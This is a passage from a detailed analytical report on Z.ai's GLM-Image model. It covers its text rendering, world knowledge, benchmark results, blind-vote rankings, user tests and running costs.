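**More text and smaller type.** CVTG-2K prompts include about eight words per picture, while a single paragraph in the "6 reasons" infographic has 31. Other open-weight models also do worse as the amount of text increases. In *UltraText Bench*, Z-Image's English score falls from 83 to 26 between the lightest and the heaviest prompts. Small type could hurt GLM-Image more, since its plan contains little information about small letters. Its collapse on charts and scientific figures is consistent with this explanation. Its wording score on TextCanvasBench is evidence against the explanation, though many of that benchmark's prompts are less crowded than a chart.

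Differences in text accuracy cannot explain why GLM-Image scores 4.4 on BizGenEval and Qwen-Image-2512 scores 39.2. Many of the benchmark's questions check whether a whole paragraph reads exactly as requested, so one wrong letter is enough to fail. But in Z.ai's table, GLM-Image is almost as accurate as Qwen-Image-2512 on long English passages, and the difference is too small to produce that gap even after the penalty rule magnifies it.

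**Long prompts.** GLM-Image evidently takes in much of what these prompts contain, even though they run to 1,400 tokens and a model might lose track of instructions that long. It scores about 70 on easy layout questions for slides, web pages and posters, and the layout prompts are as long as the text prompts.

**Output size.** Li and colleagues matched the shape of each picture to the original design, but they do not give its size in pixels, which matters for small print. On a slide 1,024 pixels wide, a 60-character line that fills half the width has 8.5 pixels per character, about half the width of one of the decoder's patches. At 2,048 pixels, each character gets 17. The comparison would be unfair to GLM-Image if it ran at the smaller size and its rivals at a larger one, but we cannot tell from the published scores whether that happened.

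Three other explanations concern the way GLM-Image in particular handles text.

**Word placement.** Unlike CVTG-2K, BizGenEval often requires a word in a particular place, such as the heading of the upper-right panel. GLM-Image's decoder has to infer where each quoted phrase belongs, and one of BizGenEval's scientific figures has more than a dozen short labels, many of similar length. Difficulty placing words is the best-supported explanation, because GLM-Image also does worse than comparable models on layout and meaning in TextCanvasBench and on position in ChartGalaxy++, while its letters and wording remain good.

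**Quotation marks.** The sample prompts in *BizGenEval* put the required text in straight quotation marks, which GLM-Image's standard code recognizes, so the code is unlikely to miss the text in general. Apostrophes are a more plausible problem. One knowledge prompt asks for a figure on Bayes' theorem and mentions "Bayes'" three times. If those are straight apostrophes, the code treats the first two as a pair of quotation marks and sends the roughly 90 words between them to the glyph encoder as text to draw. CVTG-2K's prompts avoid this problem. The stray text may do only limited damage, though, because ordinary English passages like those in LongText-Bench probably contain apostrophes too, and GLM-Image copies those passages well.

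Li and colleagues used the default settings for every model and do not mention rewriting the prompts with GLM-4.7, as Z.ai recommends. This should matter little for the text prompts, which already spell out the wording and its position, but it could matter a lot for the knowledge prompts. The elephant-toothpaste prompt, for example, cannot put the equation in quotation marks without giving away the answer, so the glyph encoder never receives it and the model has to render every symbol from the semantic tokens alone. GLM-4.7 could write out the equation and put it in quotation marks. Other open-weight models would also benefit from being given the facts, but they don't depend on quotation marks in the same way.

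GLM-Image's low scores on slides and posters most likely come from trouble with placement, made worse by strict scoring. That explanation is less convincing for charts and scientific figures, where the model scores close to zero even on easy questions. Small type may be the cause, but scores that low could also come from a fault in how the model was run, such as an unsuitable image size.

Anyone with the hardware could investigate by regenerating the 160 charts and scientific figures at 2,048 pixels, with curly apostrophes that the code ignores. If the scores rose to the level of the posters, the original settings were largely responsible for the low scores. If they stayed near zero, people could read the images and count how many requested labels were misspelled and how many were correct but misplaced.

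## Does it get facts right that the prompt does not supply?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly for GLM-Image. The closest published result is its reasoning score on OneIG-Bench, a general test that is a poor check on facts. GLM-Image scores slightly below Qwen-Image in English and highest among the listed open-weight models in Chinese. Its glyph encoder doesn't help with labels that the prompt doesn't supply, so it probably depends more than its rivals on a prompt that already contains the facts.

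### Z.ai's examples

Z.ai supports its claim about knowledge with sample pictures, including teaching diagrams, comics and posters. Wiro, a website that runs AI models for a fee, lists much the same uses for GLM-Image. Z.ai picked the samples itself, and its model card for *GLM-Image* doesn't give the number of attempts each one took. The samples are evidence that the model can produce a good diagram, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

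A sample image is evidence of the model's knowledge only if the prompt left the facts out. The model card has a showcase headed "T2I [text-to-image] with dense text and knowledge", but the only information-heavy prompt it includes is for the raspberry mousse cake, and that prompt supplies every ingredient and instruction.

The recipe in that prompt doesn't work, so even a perfect copy by GLM-Image would be useless as a recipe, however attractive the page. The recipe calls for 150 grams of flour, and the second step folds in a batter, but the batter is then chilled in a mould for four hours and never baked. The gelatin and cream on the ingredient list never appear in the steps.

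### The reasoning score in OneIG-Bench

BizGenEval has a knowledge section, but GLM-Image's score there is close to zero and may mostly reflect illegible text. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) includes a reasoning score that depends less on spelling, alongside scores for text, style, diversity and how well the picture matches the prompt. The reasoning part has 225 prompts on school subjects and common sense, in English and Chinese. One prompt is "Draw a diagram showcasing the movements in plate tectonics", followed by a few terms as hints, such as "subduction zones". The image model has to supply the rest, including which way the plates move.

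To score a picture, GPT-4o first writes an answer to the prompt in words. A network called LLM2CLIP then turns the answer and the picture into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and a program calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

LLM2CLIP is trained to produce similar lists of numbers for matching texts and pictures. The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

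The scores fall in a narrow range. The table combines English results from *OneIG-Bench* with scores for two newer models, GLM-Image and Qwen-Image. The Qwen-Image scores come from *Nucleus-Image* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning | Text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.345 | 0.857 |
| HiDream-I1 | 0.317 | 0.707 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.313 | 0.343 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.306 | 0.891 |
| GLM-Image | 0.298 | 0.969 |
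| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.294 | 0.629 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.275 | 0.865 |
| CogView4 | 0.246 | 0.641 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.207 | 0.010 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model that can barely write a word, scores 0.207, so a picture can evidently get much of the available score just by being roughly on topic. Even a perfect diagram would probably score far below 1, because a paragraph and a picture never carry quite the same information. The measure is also likely to miss many factual errors. A diagram of plate tectonics with an arrow pointing the wrong way still contains the same continents, colours and arrows as a correct one.

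The scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences can matter. In English, GLM-Image scores 0.298 and Seedream 4.5 scores 0.350. That gap is more than a third of the gap between Seedream 4.5 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. GLM-Image trails Qwen-Image by only 0.008, too little to rank them. In Chinese, GLM-Image scores 0.284, the highest of the open-weight models listed, while GPT Image 1 scores 0.300. GLM-Image is a clear improvement on Z.ai's own CogView4, which scores 0.236.

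GPT Image 1 may have an advantage here, because the reference answers come from GPT-4o and *OneIG-Bench* also lists the image model as GPT-4o. A picture from a closely related system could resemble GPT-4o's answer more than an equally correct picture from another system would. *OneIG-Bench* reports that its rankings align closely with human judgments, but acknowledges that there may be better ways to score reasoning.

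The table also suggests that text and knowledge are largely separate skills. Imagen 3 beats Seedream 3.0 on reasoning even though its text score is less than half of Seedream's. GLM-Image has the highest text score in the table but a middling reasoning score.

That text score, 0.969 in English and 0.976 in Chinese, is less impressive than it looks. In English, the formula is

text score = 1 − min(ED, 100) × (1 − CR) × (1 − WAC) / 100

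where ED is the average number of wrong characters per picture, CR the share of pictures with flawless text and WAC the share of correct words. Because the formula multiplies the three kinds of error together, the penalty shrinks quickly. Suppose that a model gets 20 characters wrong per picture on average, half its pictures are flawless and 80% of its words are correct. The penalty is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.02, so the model scores 0.98.

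GLM-Image scores 0.528 overall in English and 0.511 in Chinese on OneIG-Bench. *Nucleus-Image* explains that the overall score is the plain average of the five parts, so a high text score can offset low scores on the others. Without the text score, GLM-Image's English average would be 0.418 and Qwen-Image's 0.451.

### Does starting from a language model help?

GLM-Image probably has some knowledge of its own, because its autoregressive module began as GLM-4-9B-0414, and language models learn many facts from their training text. The short prompt for the planet poster, for example, asks for the four planets nearest the Sun without naming them or mentioning colours. GLM-4-9B-0414 had almost certainly learned their order. If that knowledge survived the later training on pictures, the module can plan a grey planet, a cream one, a blue one and a red one.

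But a model may fail to use what it has learned if it can't write the facts down first, and GLM-Image's module can't. For comparison, *DisciplineGen-1M* (2026) reports scores for BAGEL, an open-weight model that can produce both text and pictures, on a revised version of WISE, a test of world knowledge. BAGEL scored 0.35 when it drew straight away and 0.63 when it reasoned in writing first, so it already had much of the missing knowledge but needed the writing step to apply it.

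WISE has 1,000 prompts that identify their subject only indirectly. For example, a prompt might ask for Einstein's favourite instrument, and the picture should show a violin. In the original version, GPT-4o judges each picture for consistency with the intended answer, realism and beauty. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) notes that cultural prompts count for 40% of the total and biology, physics and chemistry for only 10% each. The overall score can therefore hide weaknesses in science. Qwen-Image, for instance, scores 0.62 overall but 0.40 in chemistry.

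GLM-Image appears to have no published WISE score, but related models do. The closest is X-Omni, which uses the same tokenizer and also starts with a language model. *ReasonUni* (2026) reports a score of 45 out of 100 for the X-Omni version trained with reinforcement learning. *JUICE* (2026) reports 0.50, or 50 on the same scale, for FLUX.1-dev, which X-Omni uses in modified form as its decoder. Adding a language model and semantic tokens therefore brought no visible gain in world knowledge over FLUX.1-dev alone.

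*JUICE* introduces a model that has no language model at its core but scores 0.45, the same as X-Omni. The paper attributes the model's knowledge to its training data and to the ready-made networks that encode its inputs. By contrast, *TorchUMM* (2026) found that Emu3.5, which generates pictures token by token, had by far the highest WISE score of the models it ran, at 0.633. These figures come from different papers and aren't strictly comparable, but they make it hard to predict a model's knowledge from its architecture. GLM-Image's origins therefore show only that it could have the knowledge.

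### Labels the model has to come up with

Even if the module plans the right planets, the model may still misspell their names. The short prompt doesn't quote the names, so the glyph encoder has no text to encode, and the spelling of "Mercury" has to come from the semantic tokens, which carry little information about small letters.

If this reasoning is right, GLM-Image should often draw the correct things but garble their labels, with smaller labels coming out worse. This is an inference from the code, and Z.ai has published no test of it. X-Omni is a partial counterexample because it writes long passages without a glyph encoder, but those passages appear word for word in its prompts. GLM-Image might therefore render large titles it makes up correctly and still fail on the small labels of a diagram.

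Other models also struggle with labels that the prompt doesn't supply. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) measured this with FEPBench, a set of 1,300 scientific illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each illustration, and the researchers separated the contents that the prompt mentioned from those that appeared only in the original. A label scores 0 unless its wording is exactly right, in which case it gets half a point for being readable and half for being attached to the right object.

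FEPBench covered nine models, without GLM-Image. These are the results for six of them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Objects in the prompt | Objects not in the prompt | Labels in the prompt | Labels not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.809 | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.141 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.772 | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.119 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.748 | 0.266 | 0.362 | 0.100 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.724 | 0.306 | 0.289 | 0.058 |
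| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.560 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.030 |
| Ovis-Image | 0.478 | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.023 |

Every model's score falls proportionally more for labels than for objects when the prompt leaves them out. Z-Image-Turbo keeps 41% of its score for objects but only 17% for labels. Some of the loss is harmless, because a model can omit an optional label or word it differently without making a mistake. GLM-Image's unusual design can't be the only cause of bad invented labels, because the painting stages of models like Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2-dev receive the prompt, unlike GLM-Image's, and these models lose points on labels too. A fair test of whether the design contributes would have to show that GLM-Image loses more than they do.

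Ovis-Image did very well on CVTG-2K but scored only 0.101 on labels that the prompt supplied for scientific illustrations. A high CVTG-2K score may therefore not carry over to such images.

### Tests based on textbooks and exams

GLM-Image also seems to have no published results on GenExam or MMMG, two tests of drawing across academic disciplines. GenExam's prompts are written like exam questions and cover ten subjects, from chemistry to music. *Socratic-Geo* (2026) describes the scoring for GenExam's mathematics section. Yes-or-no questions about the content count for 70% of the "relaxed" score, and spelling, logical consistency and readability count for 10% each. The "strict" score counts only pictures with full marks. Qwen-Image gets a relaxed score of 18.9 out of 100 in mathematics and a strict score of 0.

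Over all ten subjects, *DisciplineGen-1M* reports relaxed scores of 93.8 for GPT Image 2, 93.7 for Nano Banana Pro, 58.8 for Seedream 4.5, 42.9 for FLUX.2-dev and 35.8 for Qwen-Image-2512. Seedream 4.5 copies short text about as well as GLM-Image does but scores 35 points below the leaders, so we can't predict from GLM-Image's spelling how it would score on this test.

In *Knowledge Visualization*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplying the facts in the prompt. Their benchmark, KVBench, takes 150 concepts from each of six high-school subjects, with illustrations from more than 30 textbooks. Each concept has a brief prompt, taken from the textbook's caption, and a detailed prompt that describes what the illustration shows. With the brief prompt, the image model must supply the facts itself. A judge model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture,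 usually four to six, and the score is the share of questions the picture passes.

KVBench did not include GLM-Image, but it did test Qwen-Image with two added steps. In the first, called knowledge elaboration, a program expanded the brief prompt with subject facts and drawing instructions. In the second, a vision-language model checked the finished picture against a list of requirements and had the errors edited out.

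| Qwen-Image's score out of 100 | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Brief prompt | 20.1 | 25.7 |
| With the facts written out first | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| With checking and editing as well | 47.7 | 30.2 |

Writing the facts out first nearly doubled the Chinese score but added only 2.4 points in English. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and some other results are also odd. Nano Banana Pro scores 63 for geography in Chinese and 14 in English, a gap that is unlikely to reflect what it has learned about geography. The judge, which agreed with human experts on about 80% of answers, may have had trouble with some sets of pictures, or the model may not have returned them. The Chinese gain is large enough to take seriously, but its size may differ for other models.

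Most models on KVBench scored higher with the detailed prompts, but two weaker ones, Janus-Pro and OmniGen2, scored lower, apparently because they couldn't follow such long instructions. GLM-Image clearly can follow long prompts for posters, but it might have more trouble with a long description of a crowded diagram.

### How much can rewriting fix?

Z.ai recommends having GLM-4.7 rewrite the prompt. The rewrite can add both the planets' names and the quotation marks GLM-Image needs around them, so GLM-Image might gain more from rewriting than rivals that don't need the marks.

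Experiments with other models suggest that rewriting prompts leaves many errors in place. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 240 prompts to state the relevant facts as direct visual instructions. The share of pictures that met every essential requirement rose from 27% to 41%. On prompts that required reasoning, it doubled, but only to 26%. They caution that rewriting also changes how difficult the prompt is for the model, so the gain doesn't measure missing knowledge alone.

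Drawing errors probably explain many of the remaining failures. The models in *KnowVis* generally drew objects more accurately than relations and annotations, so a picture might contain the right parts but have wrong arrows, formulas or labels. GLM-Image already has trouble placing text, and supplying the facts would not fix that.

Rewriting the prompt seems to help most when it is a riddle with a simple answer. Once a language model has replaced "Einstein's favourite instrument" with "violin", almost any image model can draw it. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* lists Qwen-Image at 0.62 on WISE and at 0.83 in a second run that probably used rewritten prompts. Exam diagrams are harder to fix this way. In *DisciplineGen-1M*, a better prompt raised Qwen-Image-2512 from 35.8 to 41.0 on GenExam, and training on a large collection of academic pictures then raised it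 to 51.4.

How much rewriting helps also depends on which model does it. On the world-knowledge prompts in *GenOlympiad*, which involve things like national flags and time differences, GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 6.8 out of 100. Its score rose to 17.8 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, but stayed at 6.8 with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to improve image prompts. It is unclear how much GLM-4.7, the rewriter Z.ai recommends, adds to GLM-Image's knowledge until someone runs the same comparison with it.

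### How to test it

Yu and colleagues propose pairs of prompts that ask for the same facts, once with the facts stated and once without, and match in other respects. For GLM-Image, two more versions would help to separate missing knowledge from missing help with spelling. In one of them, as in the "FRESH BROOM" test, the glyph encoder gets words that the autoregressive module never sees. For the planet poster, the four versions would be:

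| Version | Prompt for the autoregressive module | Text for the glyph encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No names | Asks for the four planets without naming them | None |
| Plain names | Names the planets without quotation marks | None |
| Quoted names | Names the planets in quotation marks | The four names |
| Hidden names | Asks for the four planets without naming them | The four names |

If GLM-Image garbled plain names but spelled quoted names correctly, the problem would be that the decoder lacked the letters, as the design suggests. If it handled both well and failed only without names, the problem would be missing knowledge. In the version with hidden names, correct names under the right planets would mean that the module's plan already contained the right facts and the decoder lacked only the letters. Testers should shuffle the hidden names, since the decoder might otherwise get the order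 right by writing them in the sequence it received.

With 200 different prompts, each version's success rate would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect. The testers should also ask the original GLM-4-9B-0414 the same questions in text. If it answered correctly but GLM-Image still drew the wrong planets, either the knowledge was lost during training on images or the module couldn't turn it into a plan.

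## How does it compare with other models overall, in tests and in use?

Apart from its lettering, GLM-Image is a weak image generator by the standards of 2026. It follows prompts less closely than Qwen-Image in Z.ai's own tables, and it came last of 18 models on Qwen-Image-Bench, a broad test from Alibaba. In blind votes, people like its pictures about as much as the original Qwen-Image's and much less than the current leaders'. Only a handful of hands-on reports have been published, and they cover too few prompts to add much evidence.

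### Prompt following in Z.ai's tables

Z.ai's model card reports two tests of how closely pictures match their prompts. DPG-Bench uses detailed prompts that describe several objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model judges the match, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. GLM-Image scores 84.78 out of 100, compared with 88.63 for Seedream 4.5 and 88.32 for Qwen-Image. TIIF-Bench has short and long versions of its prompts. GLM-Image scores 81.01 on the short ones and 81.02 on the long ones, compared with about 86 to 87 for Qwen-Image and 88 to 91 for the leading closed models.

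These gaps are probably real, since Z.ai had no reason to understate its own model's performance. Its claim that GLM-Image is on par with mainstream diffusion models therefore seems generous, at least for prompt following. The almost identical scores for short and long prompts on TIIF-Bench are more encouraging, because they suggest that the model follows longer prompts about as well as short ones.

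DPG-Bench doesn't separate models well, though. GLM-Image beats Janus-Pro-7B, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, by only 0.6 points. But on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by blind votes, GLM-Image is 104th of 165 and Janus Pro is 164th. The gap in their ratings implies that people would prefer GLM-Image's picture almost nine times out of ten. *Qwen-Image-Bench* argues that older tests in general have a similar problem, with strong models now scoring so close together that the tests can hardly distinguish them.

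### How Qwen-Image-Bench works

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-Bench in May 2026 to test image models on what professional artists and designers want from them. It has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Language models drafted the prompts, and artists discarded or rewrote the weak ones.

A judge model called Q-Judger then scores each picture on up to 56 facets, such as whether the text is legible and free from misspellings, and whether the picture has the right number of objects. Each facet gets 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. Q-Judger skips facets that don't apply, such as spelling in a picture without text.

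Software averages the points in layers. The facets combine into 23 skills, and the skills combine into five areas: technical quality, beauty, match with the prompt, fidelity to the real world, and creative generation. The average of the areas is the picture's overall score. Suppose that a poster has excellent spelling, an acceptable text layout and a badly chosen font. If no other text facet applies, its score for text rendering is

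(100 + 60 + 0) / 3 ≈ 53

Scores below 60 are common. Even GPT Image 2, which leads in all five areas, scores only about 65 overall, partly because every model does badly on anatomy and physics.

Alibaba trained the judge on the opinions of 80 art-school graduates. They marked more than 130,000 pairs of prompts and pictures without knowing which model had made each picture, and at least three of them reviewed each pair. Senior experts also rated the pictures from 1 to 10, which produced a second ranking of the 18 models. Alibaba compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

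ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, so ρ is 1 − 444/5,814, or 0.92. No model's two ranks differ by more than four places, and GLM-Image is last in both rankings.

### Last place, but good lettering

GLM-Image scored 48.19 with Chinese prompts and 47.86 with English ones. In Chinese, Qwen-Image-2512 scored 52.06 and Nano Banana Pro scored 59.45. Scores at the bottom were very close, with Kling Image 2.1 only 0.07 points ahead of GLM-Image in Chinese and Qwen-Image 0.62 points ahead in English.

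The experts saw much larger differences between the models than the judge did. They gave GLM-Image 2.40 out of 10, Qwen-Image 2.70, Qwen-Image-2512 5.45 and Nano Banana Pro 8.63. GLM-Image had the lowest rating in each of the five areas.

The judge's more detailed scores show where the model is strong and where it is weak. These are for English prompts.

| Skill or facet | GLM-Image | Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 | Seedream 4.5 | GPT Image 2 |
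|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47.9 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| Text rendering | 57.1 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 65.7 | 80.6 |
| Graphic design | 55.5 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 93.9 |
| Information visualization | 27.4 | 24.1 | 26.2 | 46.0 | 85.1 |
| Requested colours | 58.4 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| Cause and effect | 18.6 | 21.7 | 27.2 | 41.4 | 54.5 |

The 18 models differ more on text rendering than on any other skill. GLM-Image ranks last overall but does far better on this skill, scoring 14 points higher than Qwen-Image and 16 higher than Qwen-Image-2512, though 9 lower than Seedream 4.5. It also does well in Chinese, where it scores 56.8 on the spelling facet, compared with 50.1 for GPT Image 1 and 26.2 for FLUX.2 Max, a closed relative of FLUX.2-dev.

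Good lettering hardly affects the overall score. Text rendering is one of six skills in creative generation, which is one of five areas. If every skill applies to a picture, text makes up a thirtieth of its score (1/5 × 1/6), so a 16-point lead adds about half a point. The share rises when fewer skills apply, but pictures without text don't count towards the text rendering score. For someone who mainly makes posters, the rows for text and graphic design are more useful than GLM-Image's overall rank.

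GLM-Image's advantage over the two Qwen-Image models nearly disappears in information visualization. This facet covers whether a picture shows abstract or scientific concepts from the prompt clearly and accurately, which is close to what Z.ai promises for popular-science diagrams. Since a pass is worth 60 points, GLM-Image's score of 27.4 means at most 46% of the relevant pictures passed. GPT Image 2 scores 85.1, so the task is feasible.

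GLM-Image does no better on the broader world-knowledge score, which combines information visualization with how accurately a model draws animals, real objects, historical periods and cultural details. In English, it scores 22.8, against 21.5 for Qwen-Image and 31.2 for Qwen-Image-2512. The score reflects drawing skill as well as knowledge, because a model may have learned what a horse looks like and still draw its legs badly.

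### Colours and positions

GLM-Image's low score for colours may come from its design. Because the diffusion decoder never receives the prompt, the colour of a "dark green door" has to come from the semantic tokens, which are better suited to recording that a patch shows a door than to recording the door's exact shade. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, GLM-Image should confuse similar shades, such as navy and royal blue, more often than red and blue.

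GLM-Image does better at placing objects to the left or right of each other, or above or below. It scores 52.6 in English, slightly more than Qwen-Image (51.8) and Qwen-Image-2512 (51.9). In Chinese, it scores 53.6, about the same as Qwen-Image-2512. So its trouble with labels on slides and charts probably doesn't come from a general inability to arrange a picture.

GLM-Image trails other models most consistently in prompt following. It ranks last in this area in both languages, though it is slightly ahead of Qwen-Image in technical quality. It also trails in prompt following on DPG-Bench and TIIF-Bench, and it had the lowest score on general prompts in WeGenBench.

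### Is Alibaba's test fair to a rival?

Alibaba makes the Qwen-Image models, so it had an interest in Z.ai scoring low. It also chose the prompts, recruited the experts and trained the judge. But the results don't look like simple favouritism. The original Qwen-Image came 16th in Chinese and 17th in English, while Google and OpenAI, also competitors of Alibaba, took the top four places. The judge ranked Qwen-Image-2512 four places lower than the experts did.

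GLM-Image and Qwen-Image are so close that a slight bias could decide which comes last, but it could not plausibly explain the 11-point gap between GLM-Image and Nano Banana Pro. GLM-Image might also do better if GLM-4.7 rewrote the prompts, as Z.ai recommends, particularly the short ones.

Alibaba has released both the prompts and the judge, so outsiders can repeat the test. InclusionAI, another Chinese developer, has used it to evaluate its own model. In September 2026, *LLaDA-Image* reported scores of 53.53 in English and 53.38 in Chinese, more than five points above GLM-Image in each language, and described these as the best results for an open-source model. The model's painting network has 6 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GLM-Image's decoder.

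### Blind votes

Human preferences provide a check that doesn't depend on Alibaba. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows visitors two pictures made from the same prompt and asks which they prefer, without naming the models. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Under the usual formula, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

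share = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In late September 2026, GLM-Image had a rating of 889, with a margin of error of 7 points, from 5,179 samples, and ranked 104th of 165 entries. The last column below shows the formula's result for GLM-Image and some of its rivals.

| Rival | Rating | GLM-Image's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 888 | 50% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 941 | 43% |
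| Qwen-Image-2512 | 998 | 35% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 1000 | 35% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1023 | 32% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1035 | 30% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1100 | 23% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 15% |

GLM-Image's tie with Qwen-Image supports Alibaba's results, which also had the two models almost level. FLUX.2-dev was far behind GLM-Image on WeGenBench's text measures, but people would be expected to prefer its pictures to GLM-Image's about two times out of three. A lead in text therefore matters little to the average voter. Most voters probably judge the whole picture, and many everyday prompts don't ask for any text.

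Age only partly explains GLM-Image's low position. Twenty-two open-weight entries rank above it, although some are variants of the same model. Several were already available when Z.ai released GLM-Image, including FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512, Z-Image-Turbo and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Seedream 4.5, which was about as good at short text, was also well ahead in general appeal.

The margin of error covers only random variation in the votes. In an older copy of the ranking, apparently from early summer 2026, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. By September it was 85 points behind, with 1020 to GPT Image 1.5's 1105. The company had shifted the whole scale, which explains why both scores fell but not why the gap opened. The mix of prompts or voters may have changed. GLM-Image's rank of 104 could change for similar reasons, so its distance from the leaders is more informative.

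Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, runs a separate ranking based on votes. On 29 November 2026, GLM-Image was 81st of 88 models in its Art category, ten places below Qwen-Image and one above OpenAI's DALL-E 3, from 2023. On 21 November, it was 77th of 87 in another category, apparently for 3D modelling. A ranking for posters or diagrams would be more relevant to Z.ai's claims, but these rankings confirm that GLM-Image has little general appeal.

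### The leaders in late 2026

OpenAI has the best closed models in both rankings, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 is the best open-weight one.

| Ranking | Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Late September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 |
| Arena, Art | 29 November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 1,422 | Qwen-Image-2.1, about 1,220 |

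The ratings come from different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. Arena lists Qwen-Image-2.1 at 86% of the leader's score, which makes it sound closer than it is. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would raise the percentage without changing any votes. The difference of about 200 points is more meaningful, and implies that Qwen-Image-2.1 would win roughly a quarter of votes against the leader. The Artificial Analysis ratings imply 28%.

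A second OpenAI model, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, is effectively tied for first place on Arena. It was 4 points behind GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst in the Art category and 1 point ahead in the ranking of 21 November. The highest-scoring models from other companies in the Art category were Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 (1,376), xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (1,331) and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 (1,307).

The competition has changed a lot since GLM-Image came out. In February 2026, a month after its release, GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's general ranking with 1248 points, followed by Nano Banana Pro with 1237, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). By late November, Nano Banana Pro was 23rd in the Art category. The two rankings cover different categories, so the size of the drop is approximate, but a model that matched Nano Banana Pro would no longer be near the front.

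### What users found

The best-known hands-on test of GLM-Image is unfavourable. Carl Franzen tried an online demo on release day for VentureBeat, asking for an infographic of the major constellations visible from the United States that day. He wanted each constellation labelled, with a faded picture of its namesake behind the lines. GLM-Image delivered "maybe 20% or less" of the requested content, while Nano Banana Pro handled the prompt well.

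The headline of Franzen's article nevertheless says GLM-Image beats Nano Banana Pro at complex text. That claim is based on Z.ai's CVTG-2K scores, which Franzen calls a "generational leap", rather than on the constellation test. Franzen also treats a gap on OneIG-Bench, 0.578 against 0.528, as a measure of beauty, although that overall score averages five abilities, including text.

The CVTG-2K benchmark supplies every word in quotation marks, while Franzen's infographic prompt doesn't name a single constellation. The model therefore had to supply the constellations in the January sky, draw their star patterns and spell their names without help. If the demo used the standard code, the glyph encoder received an empty string. Franzen thinks Nano Banana Pro's access to Google Search explains much of the difference between it and GLM-Image.

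A fairer test of text rendering would have listed the labels, such as "Orion", "Taurus" and "Gemini", and described where each should go. But Franzen's test resembles how many people use image models. Someone who wants a quick infographic may not know which constellations to list, and having to look them up first is a disadvantage. Franzen still saw a use for GLM-Image at companies that need low costs, control over their data or a model they can customize.

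GLM-Image has a better chance of doing well on prompts written to suit it. Wiro's *glm image text rendering in 6 prompt tests* used exact strings, lists or explicit labels, and followed the model card's advice on quotation marks. These prompts are much closer to how Z.ai intends people to use the model. But Wiro sells access to GLM-Image, so it had a reason to make the model look good, and it chose the prompts itself.

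Six prompts would prove very little even if every picture came out perfect. A model that succeeds 61% of the time has a 5% chance of six successes in a row:

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

By the same standard, a tester would need 29 successes in a row to rule out a success rate below 90%. A single failure is even weaker evidence, since a model with a 90% success rate will still fail on one in ten first attempts. The complaint about Polish text, made soon after release, has the same limitation, quite apart from its unsupported quotation marks.

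A useful hands-on comparison would give GLM-Image and Nano Banana Pro the same 50 or so prompts, chosen before anyone had seen any images, and publish every result. Half the prompts could supply the wording in straight double quotation marks, and half could require the model to supply the facts. If GLM-Image kept up with Nano Banana Pro on the first half but did far worse on the second, Z.ai's benchmark and Franzen's experience would both be right.

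## What does it cost to run, and does speeding it up spoil the text?

GLM-Image takes about a minute to make a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture on one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and needs about 38 GB of memory. Better software can roughly halve the time and should leave the pictures unchanged. Cutting the number of denoising steps is much riskier. When researchers at Tsinghua University went from 50 steps to four, word accuracy on CVTG-2K fell from 91% to 15%, and extra training on text raised it only to 50%.

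### Where the time goes

Both halves of the model are slow. vLLM-Omni's *GLM-Image for text-to-image and image editing*, a guide to running the model with an extension of vLLM, reports timings on two A800s, close relatives of NVIDIA's A100. Of the 61.1 seconds in total, the autoregressive module took 24.7 seconds, or about 52 tokens per second, and the diffusion decoder took 33.8 seconds, or about 0.68 seconds per denoising step.

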